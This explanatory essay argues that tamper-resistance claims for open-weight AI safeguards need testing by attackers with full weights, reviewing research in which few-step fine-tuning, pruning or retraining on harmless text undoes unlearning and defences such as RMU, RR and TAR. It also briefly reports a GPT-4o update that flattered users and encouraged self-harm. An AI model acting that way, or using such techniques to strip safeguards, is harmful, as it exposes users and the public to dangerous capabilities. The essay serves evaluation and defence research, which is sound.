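# Why testing tamper-resistant AI safeguards seems to require attackers with full model weights

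## What a tamper-resistance claim promises and who must test it

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection built into an AI model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, and meant to keep working after someone deliberately changes them. Interest in such safeguards grew with open-weight models, whose developers put the weights online for anyone to download. Research groups have published methods that looked strong in their own tests, but other groups have since removed several of these protections, sometimes with few resources. This led to the argument that no one should call a safeguard tamper-resistant until attackers with a full copy of the model, free to alter it, have tried to remove the protection and failed. If this is right, it is a problem for any developer who wants to keep a model private and still have outsiders vouch for its safeguards.

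### Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every possible next piece of text. The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers the model multiplies by, and they hold what it learned in training. Even a small model has several billion of them. Activations are the intermediate results, which differ for every input and exist only while the model processes that input.

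Training sets the weights. A program measures how badly the model predicted some text (the loss) and then computes the gradient, a list stating how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one training step is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Pretraining repeats this step over a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a finished model with far fewer, more targeted examples, and takes a tiny fraction of the resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes even less because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters. After a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse dangerous requests, a stranger with a copy of the weights can use the same procedure to train it to comply.

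### What is left once the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add protections outside the model. Classifiers can block some requests and answers, staff can look for accounts that show signs of abuse, and the company can withdraw a version that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example of such a withdrawal. Outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version.

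None of these protections is part of the model, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run it on their own hardware without the filter program. They have no account to suspend, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Any protection for an open-weight model therefore has to be in the weights on the day of release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) states that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is a little too strong, since the same framework ranks filtering of training data among the most durable defences available.

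Developers have three main ways to build a safeguard into a model's weights. Refusal training shows the model examples of declined requests and rewards it for declining, which changes its behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge. Many unlearning methods scramble the activations that hazardous text produces while keeping those for ordinary text steady. Data filtering removes hazardous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns them. Some developers then add tamper-resistant training, in which they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack fails.

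In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe plain refusal training as trivial to remove by tampering, either with a few steps of fine-tuning or by deleting selected parts of the network. They call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can remove it only with significantly more difficulty. The second claim is much weaker than the first, and much of the disagreement over testing arises because developers show only that a safeguard is harder to remove, while readers take them to mean that it cannot be removed.

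### Kinds of attack, and how researchers score them

Attacks on a safeguard differ in what the attacker changes.

| Attack class | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input space | Only the text given to the model | The ability to send prompts; some methods also use gradients to search for them |
| Latent space | The activations, while the model runs | Control over the running model |
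| Weight space | The weights, by fine-tuning, pruning (deleting parts) or direct editing | A copy of the weights, or a service that makes changes on request |

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classes latent-space and weight-space attacks as "model tampering" and compares six of them with five input-space attacks.

The usual benchmark for hazardous biology knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. Che and colleagues measured a score of about 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, before any unlearning. Developers of unlearning methods want to lower that score to about 25% and keep it there under attack. However, a low score can have causes other than lost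 knowledge. Qi and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might lose the ability to produce the right answer letter and still explain the material correctly in free text.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the case for testing with full weights runs as follows.

1. A claim of tamper resistance is a claim about every attacker within a stated threat model.
2. When an attack fails, this shows that the particular attack failed, and no more.
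3. The failure of a weaker attacker says little about what a stronger attacker could do.
4. People who hold open weights can make any change to them that they choose.
5. So a test of tamper resistance for open weights has to include attackers with that same freedom.

A threat model, a term from computer security, is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence itself, because without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the developer's claim or any experiment would. They also call robustness a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

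A little notation makes the logic easier to check. Let A be the set of changes that the threat model allows, and let H be the hazardous ability left in the model after a change, for instance its WMDP-Bio score. The developer claims that H stays below some level τ whatever the attacker does:

max over a in A of H(a(θ)) ≤ τ.

A tester can try only a finite subset T of A. The worst result in T can't exceed the worst result in A, so testing gives a lower bound on the danger. If the tester finds a result above τ, the claim is false. If every result is below τ, the worst result in A could still exceed it. The definition should also count an attack as successful only if the model stays generally capable, as *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) does, because a model that complies with every harmful request in gibberish is of no use to the attacker.

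An attacker with a model's weights can do everything that an attacker limited to prompts can do, and much more. Carlini and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who do not. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

Casper and colleagues write that holders of open weights can fine-tune a model, prune it, quantise it (store its weights at lower precision), merge it with other models, or distil it by training a second model on its outputs. Each method has many variants, because the attacker also chooses the training data and the length of training. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender commits to a fixed defence before release, while the attacker sees the released weights before deciding how much to train them. Training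 the defence for longer does not remove this advantage, because the attacker can always respond with more training.

The premises concern the freedom to change the weights, not who should own the copy. A developer's own staff already have this freedom. An outside evaluator might have it inside a locked facility, or have much of it through a remote service that trains the model on request. Whether such arrangements give testers enough freedom is an empirical question. In principle, a mathematical proof that no permitted change can do the damage would make testing unnecessary.

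### Restricted access can refute but not confirm

The lower bound means that a simple test with limited access can be enough to refute a tamper-resistance claim. If a developer announces that a model has permanently lost its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and a tester using only a chat window extracts that knowledge by rephrasing the question, the claim is false. The tester doesn't need the weights to show this, because an attacker with the weights can do anything a prompt-only attacker can.

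Suppose the same tester spends a month at the chat window and finds nothing. This is some evidence about what other people could do through a chat window, but it is weak because no one can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible inputs of twenty tokens (the word fragments a model reads) than particles in the known universe. The result is almost no evidence about what people could do by fine-tuning the model. Restricted testing could support the larger claim only with additional evidence, such as data showing that success in the restricted attack reliably tracks success in the unrestricted one.

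Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the threat model the defender stated. If a developer promises resistance only to fine-tuning, someone who removes the safeguard by pruning has learned something important about how useful the safeguard is, but has not disproved the developer's claim.

Failing to break a safeguard doesn't prove that it resists tampering, even when the tester has full weights. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing of tampering attacks as computationally prohibitive, and add that no one yet understands in general which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant. Random trials can't replace exhaustive testing because they can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1%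 chance of catching. Full weights may well be necessary for testing a claim of tamper resistance, but they are not sufficient to establish it. Failed attacks by a tester with full weights do support the claim, and the support is stronger when the attempts are more skilled, varied and persistent.

### Average cases and worst cases

Whether it is fair to judge a safeguard by its single worst failure depends on what the safeguard is for. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns adversaries. Accidents have fairly stable causes, so one can estimate how often they happen and work to reduce the average loss. Adversaries look for a weak spot and exploit it deliberately. In the paper's example, an attacker who has found a fault can trigger it every time, even if an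 accident would trigger it only once in a million times. The sensible measure for security is therefore the maximum loss an adversary can cause.

For open-weight models, it makes sense to ask how well a safeguard holds up both on average and in the worst case. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless records may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. A safeguard that prevents this supports an average-case claim, and is worth having even if a determined attacker could remove it in an afternoon. A promise that the model will not help anyone build a weapon is a worst-case claim. Averages are misleading for this kind of claim because one successful attempt in a hundred is enough to remove the safeguard.

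Open release makes this worse because one attacker's success can be shared with everyone. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, but note that a capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. This seems to be the best reason for testing against the strongest attackers, even when most of the people one worries about are amateurs.

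The worst-case standard applies to the safeguard, though, and breaking a safeguard is not yet a catastrophe. Critics of jailbreak research often say that the bomb instructions from a jailbroken model are naive and impractical. Qi, Huang and colleagues reply that guardrails are worth studying in themselves because future models will have more dangerous capabilities to guard. That is a fair defence of the research, but a tamper test still shows only whether the safeguard fails, which is not enough to establish that the model is dangerous.

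### Claims with a limit, and the fifteen-minute safe

A claim of unlimited tamper resistance is almost certainly false. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and an attacker with unlimited resources could retrain the whole model. Any claim worth testing therefore has a limit, and whoever makes the claim should state that limit.

Qi and colleagues take their example of this from safe makers. Safes are rated for resisting a specified attack rather than sold as impossible to open. The TL-15 rating, for example, is one of the classes that ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) defines by a test attack on the door and front face. According to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers attack the safe with a restricted kit that includes grinding points, pressure devices and drills up to half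 an inch in diameter. The safe earns its rating if, after fifteen minutes, they have neither opened the door nor cut a hole of six square inches. Only time when a tool is engaged counts. For gun safes, UL Solutions' *anti theft device testing and certification* page describes a five-minute attack by one technician with common hand tools at the lowest level, and a ten-minute attack by two technicians with heavier equipment at the next.

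A developer could rate a safeguard the same way, against stated kinds of change and a stated attack budget, meaning the training steps, examples, repeated runs and money an attacker may use. This is the most important qualification to the argument for full weights, because testers need less freedom to check a narrower claim. They still need some, though. The people who certify a TL-15 safe use drills on it themselves, and someone who certifies that a model withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning must likewise be able to fine-tune it by that amount, in whatever ways the rating allows.

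The comparison with safes may also not carry over well. A fifteen-minute rating is meaningful for a safe because a burglar expects an alarm, a guard or daylight, but no one interrupts a person with a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which concerns prompt attacks, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) grant their attacker plentiful computing power and deny that a defence is secure in the cryptographers' sense if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it. A limited rating can still be true and useful if the limit is near what real attackers would find expensive, but a few hundred training steps would be far below that.

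### Where the standard came from

The demand for testing against strong, well-informed attackers is older than open-weight language models. It grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences, tested them against the standard attacks of the day, and reported success.

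*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. The standard attacks followed the gradient towards a damaging input, and seven of the defences relied on making that gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a step through which no gradient can pass. The damaging inputs still existed, and attacks that approximated the missing gradient or averaged over the randomness defeated six of these defences completely and one in part. The researchers took the defences as the conference had accepted them, so a choice of easy targets cannot explain the result. Another defence, which trained the classifier directly on adversarial examples, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the researchers did not dispute the claims made for it.

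An adaptive attack is one designed after studying the particular defence, and after 2018 such attacks became the expected standard for evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though their developers had already tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models, where they bypassed twelve published defences against malicious prompts. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

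This history also bears on who should do the testing, which the numbered premises did not cover. The researchers who built those thirteen defences had complete access to their own models. They knew the rules and tried to follow them, but still missed attacks that other people found. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that you are "the easiest person to fool", and advise anyone who has built a defence to switch entirely to trying to destroy it. That is hard to do with months of your own work. Testers therefore need full access, and it seems they should also have no stake in the result, although the evidence for this second requirement is a track record rather than a deduction.

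Tamper-resistant safeguards face a stronger attacker than defences against adversarial examples do. In the adversarial-examples literature, a white-box attacker could read a model's weights but change only its input. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues mentioned an attacker who flips bits in the weights as an example of someone so unconstrained that those defences could reasonably ignore them. Yet anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights. Zloczower and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both apply that literature's adaptive standard to this stronger attacker. Qi and colleagues do so by testing RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards that failed when the researchers reran the original attacks with small variations.

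## Unlearned biology knowledge: what prompts missed and retraining recovered

A model that scores near 25% on WMDP-Bio after unlearning may have lost its hazardous biology knowledge, or it may still hold the knowledge but fail to use it. The difference matters to an attacker with the weights, who can revive hidden knowledge with a little training but would have to teach lost knowledge again from documents. The obvious test is to train the unlearned model on hazardous text, but if its score rises, the text may have either revived old knowledge or taught the model the answers.

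### Separating hidden knowledge from new knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split facts into two sets to test whether retraining recovers unlearned knowledge or teaches it again. They collected facts of the same kind that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on one set (T), and then questioned it about the other (V). Retraining on T can't teach the model V, so if it then answers questions about V correctly, those facts must have stayed in its weights after unlearning.

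Training a model on one fact can unlock another, probably because unlearning methods mostly train the model to fail on a general type of question rather than deleting facts one at a time. Training it to answer some of those questions then restores its ability to answer the others too.

Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The information is gone only if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

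I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this for a model with billions of parameters, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy on V. Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

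The original model gets the same retraining so that any benefit from practising the question format affects both of the scores being divided. A rate of 100% means that the unlearning removed nothing the test can detect. The rate stays above zero even after complete removal, because the questions have four options and a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scores 80%, a model that has lost all the knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 31%.

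The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations for unwanted text towards a random direction. Gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on text worth keeping. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger applied these to historical dates, to exam questions from unrelated subjects, and to a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions, cutting its biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. In each test, T had 628 items and V had 157. The unlearning used plain sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not appear to have unlearned the facts just by forgetting a format.

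Among unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was above 88% for every method. Retraining still recovered most of the accuracy lost on the historical dates even when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on unrelated material to 25%.

The result was different for facts the model had learned only in later fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people, then tried to remove that knowledge. RMU again hid the facts without removing them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, close to the rate from guessing. Many unlearning studies use invented facts because they are easy to control. This result suggests that such studies can make a method look more robust than it would be for knowledge learned in pretraining, which includes hazardous biology knowledge.

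The birthday experiment also shows how much the test depends on the facts being independent. In an early version, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the information. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and remove the duplicates, and most of the recovery then disappeared for the two methods other than RMU. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2% on the questions about V.

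A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid every fact in its own separate way, retraining on T might not recover V, and the facts would look lost when they were not. Deeb and Roger tried to create this case by training a model to hide some birthdays while still reporting others of the same kind. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They add that a more natural case might behave differently. The retraining test also covers only facts, because nobody can easily divide a skill such as programming into parts that don't help with each other.

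### Retraining on text that has nothing to do with the secret

The attacker in that test already holds part of the forgotten material. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can restore most of the lost performance without it. The researchers tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and a public version of it that had gone through RMU. The original scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio and the RMU version 29.9%. Fine-tuning the RMU version on ten examples from the material that unlearning is supposed to preserve, which by design excludes the knowledge under test, raised its score to 61.6%.

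Ten harmless passages cannot contain the answers to the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, so this result is very strong evidence of hidden knowledge. The attack lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, by less than two percentage points, so the attacker ends up with a model that still works. The same attack raised the WMDP-Bio score of a model unlearned by negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, from 29.5% to 52.7%. A third model, given only ordinary refusal training on the same topics, went from 27.9% to 57.0%. On this evidence, RMU was no harder to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on.

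In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried both prompts and retraining on the same unlearned models. They tested models unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, which raises the loss on unwanted text. The prompts, which needed no access to the weights, put five worked exam questions before the real question, reworded it (for instance as a poem or without technical terms), or translated it into another language. The retraining used ordinary web text. The models scored as follows on WMDP-Bio.

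| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | Best prompt | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |

The prompts recovered part of the lost accuracy, and retraining on web text recovered practically all of it. Some of the prompt gains are less impressive than they look. Scores far below 25% mean that the model often didn't answer, and Doshi and Stickland counted a missing answer as wrong. Łucki and colleagues instead took the option the model gave the highest probability, which is why the public RMU model scores 29.9% in their work and 14.6% in Doshi and Stickland's. Llama-3-8B after LLMU scored 3.0% overall but was right 59% of the time when it did answer. Its jump to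 37.4% with prompting therefore came largely from answering more often.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh et al., 2026) offers an explanation of why training on harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge. In a linear layer, the gradient for each weight is scaled by the activation that feeds into it, so training can change only the weights that the training text uses. Most unlearning methods make small changes to weights throughout the network, including many that ordinary text uses, so training on ordinary text can disturb those changes. An edit confined to weights that matter for the forgotten subject and little else should survive such training.

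Chen and colleagues built a pruning method on this idea and tested it on the cybersecurity part of WMDP with a 14-billion-parameter model that started at 58.3%. After RMU the model scored 47.9%, and retraining on harmless data brought it back to 55.2%. After pruning it scored 42.9%, and the same retraining left it at 41.7%. But pruning also cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, a large loss for a model meant to be useful. They also accept that their argument weakens once the attacker has some of the forgotten material, because that material activates the channels that the edit needs to stay idle.

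According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on WMDP's hazardous cybersecurity text restores forgotten biology knowledge, and vice versa. This is easier to explain if unlearning taught the model one habit that suppresses both than if it removed each body of knowledge separately.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made the fullest comparison of prompts with tampering. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each run, giving 64 models. They added a 65th, published by the developers of TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training.

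The methods included gradient difference, RMU, and RMU with latent adversarial training (RMU + LAT), which disturbs the model's activations during unlearning. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations for hazardous topics in unrelated directions, and PB&J alters activations with projections chosen to damage the unwanted knowledge and little else. RepNoise, like TAR, was designed to resist fine-tuning attacks.

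Each model then faced eleven attacks. Of the five input-space attacks, two used gradients to search for a damaging string of text, one searched for strings to which the model assigns high probability, one had a second language model write and revise the prompt, and one was a handwritten prompt. The six tampering attacks were pruning, two kinds of interference with activations, and three kinds of fine-tuning: LoRA on harmless text, LoRA on biology papers, and training all the weights on biology papers. Every attack had to work for any question, so none could succeed by forcing one particular answer. A tester with only a chat window could not have run the two gradient searches, so the prompt results below are better than such a tester could expect.

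To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score. Write W for accuracy on WMDP-Bio and G for general ability, with M as the original model and M′ as the unlearned one. The score is

S(M′) = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [G(M) − G(M′)]) ÷ [W(M) − 0.25].

The first bracket is the loss in hazardous accuracy, the second is the loss in general ability, and the division scales the score so that 1 means a perfect outcome and 0 means no change. General ability is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice exams, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench counts for half, and because it has the model write long answers, it also measures fluency.

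All WMDP-Bio figures are fractions of questions answered correctly. For RR, this fraction fell from 0.70 to 0.26, and general ability fell from about 0.65 to 0.64. RR's score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. Che and colleagues then took the highest-scoring version from each method and recorded the most damage done by any attack in each class.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
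|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The best prompt attack raised the unlearned models' scores by 1 to 14 percentage points, and the best tampering attack raised them by 8 to 47. RR had the best unlearning score, and none of the five prompt attacks recovered more than two points, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have had good reason to approve it. But tampering recovered 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed.

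The fine-tuning probably did not teach the model the answers, even though some of it used biology papers. In the row for the original model, tampering raised the score by only one point, so the same sort of training seems to teach very little that is new. This check is less clean than Deeb and Roger's split, because a model already at 70% has less to gain, but the speed of the recovery supports the same conclusion.

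Che and colleagues report that this recovery took at most 16 training steps, although their appendix lists some fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50. Even a single step on biology text from outside the hazardous set raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning needed a few dozen passes through the model at most, while the gradient-guided prompt searches needed thousands.

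TAR looks like the exception. According to the paper's text, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points, though the largest gain in the paper's table is eight. But the TAR model could barely write. Its MT-Bench score was 0.12, against 0.78 for the original, which lowered its unlearning score to 0.09. Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable" for this reason. A model this impaired is hard to misuse, but few people would want to release it. Gradient difference damaged the model's fluency about as badly (0.13) and gave no protection.

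### What one kind of attack predicts about another

Evaluators could do without the weights if the results of prompt attacks reliably predicted those of tampering attacks. Che and colleagues could check this with a table of gains in WMDP-Bio accuracy, which had a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks. They ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences in a table, and counted models with better unlearning scores more heavily.

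Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks. They would cover only about 27% if the attacks were independent and varied equally, so a model's weakness to one attack does help predict its weakness to others. This doesn't justify restricted testing, because the largest pattern mainly separates the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. The success rates of prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks varied much more. A fifth prompt attack would therefore mostly repeat what the first four showed, without showing how vulnerable the model is to fine-tuning.

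Tampering results predict prompt-attack results better than the reverse. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the more successful of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Co-authors at the institute ran these attacks, and the co-authors who had built the defences did not have access to them. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the institute's attacks on 60 of the 65 models.

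So a developer can fine-tune its own model and use the result as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might recover. If fine-tuning recovers very little, prompts will probably recover very little too. This is useful even for a company that never releases its weights, because it can't foresee every jailbreak. But the estimate can be far too cautious. For RepNoise, fine-tuning reached 0.65 while no prompt attack got above 0.30, so a developer who relied on the higher figure would greatly overstate the danger from users who can only send prompts.

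The tampering score is an upper bound on the prompt score, so a low prompt score doesn't show that the tampering score is also low. After the best prompt attack, RR and TAR were practically the same, at 0.28 and 0.29. After tampering, they were at 0.66 and 0.36. RMU did worse than RR against prompts but better against tampering, so the prompt results would have ranked those two in the wrong order for tamper resistance.

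*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives an even stronger reason to distrust outputs. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Any ordinary input-output test on that material would have suggested that the bilingual model had forgotten its Korean. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened with multiplication and division in a model trained on arithmetic. These models had only about 100 million parameters, and their outputs matched on the data in the experiment, not on every conceivable input. Still, few real evaluators could hope for a closer match, and the outputs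 did not reveal which model still had the knowledge.

The failure of one prompt attack is also weak evidence that others will fail. *REBEL* (2026) tested an evolutionary search for prompts on a sample of 100 WMDP-Bio questions. Ordinary attacks left the unlearned models near 25%, but the new search extracted answers from the same models. Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% against RMU by adapting a published prompt attack that was thought to be ineffective against it.

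The evidence for treating fine-tuning as a ceiling is also limited. All 65 models derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently. Most are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so the 64-out-of-65 result rests on far fewer than 65 independent cases. In a smaller experiment with nine chat models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning usually beat the standard prompt attacks but did not generally beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

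Che and colleagues also used tampering results on WMDP-Bio to predict scores on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, but most of the correlations were weak after they controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores. Adding tampering attacks to prompt attacks modestly improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack (with four predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83) but did not improve forecasts of the average one.

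### Unlearning robustness in 2026

Unlearning applied to a finished model is still easy to reverse. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested ten earlier defences on WMDP-Bio, including RMU, RR, ELM, RepNoise and TAR. They used ordinary fine-tuning and varied only the learning rate (the size of each training step). Accuracy eventually passed 60% with every defence. For RMU, RR and ELM, this took about 40 steps or fewer at every learning rate except the lowest.

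At the lowest rate, the TAR model was still at 31% after about 500 steps, and anyone who had stopped there would have reported a robust safeguard. At each of the higher rates, it passed 60% within about 130 steps. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model only at a rate chosen by someone else could therefore get the wrong answer, even with seemingly generous access. Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that makes ordinary fine-tuning break down, then proved that an informed attacker can undo it, along with a broad class of similar defences, by making the model moderately larger.

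Newer methods continue to get better results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents one that kept Zephyr-7B from recovering WMDP-Bio knowledge under relearning attacks that easily undid NPO. The people who designed the defence also ran these attacks, so it is too early to count this as a success.

A more promising approach is to train a new model instead of repairing a finished one. Lee and colleagues found that when they trained a model from random weights to copy an unlearned one, the copy relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. The copy learns the unlearned model's behavior without the knowledge that model only hides. A less compute-intensive version damages the unlearned model with noise and then repairs it by copying. In their small-scale tests, it matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with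 60 to 80% of the computing power.

Other groups plan for removal from the start. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers the unwanted knowledge into designated parameters during pretraining, and the resulting model resisted adversarial fine-tuning where conventional unlearning did not. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with components that a developer can switch off. In its tests, a model with the Harry Potter component off relearned the material at about the same speed as a model that had never been trained on the books.

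Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report the most recent figures in *DETER*. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and left most medical documents out of the training data. They also paused normal training at intervals throughout pretraining to push the models away from some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model to the level of one trained on all the data.

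At the largest model size, adding RMU after pretraining raised the number of tokens the attacker needed to about 1.5 times that of filtering alone. Suppression during pretraining raised it to about 20 times, and this advantage had grown with each increase in model size. Even so, the attacker needed only 2.1 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the model.

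## Two safeguards that passed their authors' tests: RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise and TAR are harder test cases than ordinary unlearning because their developers designed them to stop fine-tuning attacks and attacked their own models before publishing. Both groups had the weights, stated a threat model and reported strong results. Qi and colleagues then reran the attacks within the same threat models and broke both safeguards. They released their re-evaluation in December 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

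### How RepNoise works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argued that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities inside a model and only routes around them, so a little fine-tuning brings them back. RepNoise tries to damage the abilities themselves. It trains the finished model further on a loss with three parts:

L = L_harmless − β · L_harmful + α · L_noise.

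L_harmless is the prediction loss on ordinary text, and lowering it keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, which makes harmful answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random (Gaussian) noise, and training lowers it layer by layer. The constants β and α weight the last two terms.

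RepNoise includes a noise term because a model can give harmful answers a very low probability and still represent the harmful question in full detail. An attacker then has to retrain only the last step, from representation to answer. If the activations look like noise whatever the question was, the later layers can't recover the information about it that the earlier layers have lost.

Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a successful defence. An attack should need as many training steps as possible, the model should keep its ordinary abilities, the protection should cover harmful examples outside the defence's training data, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model.

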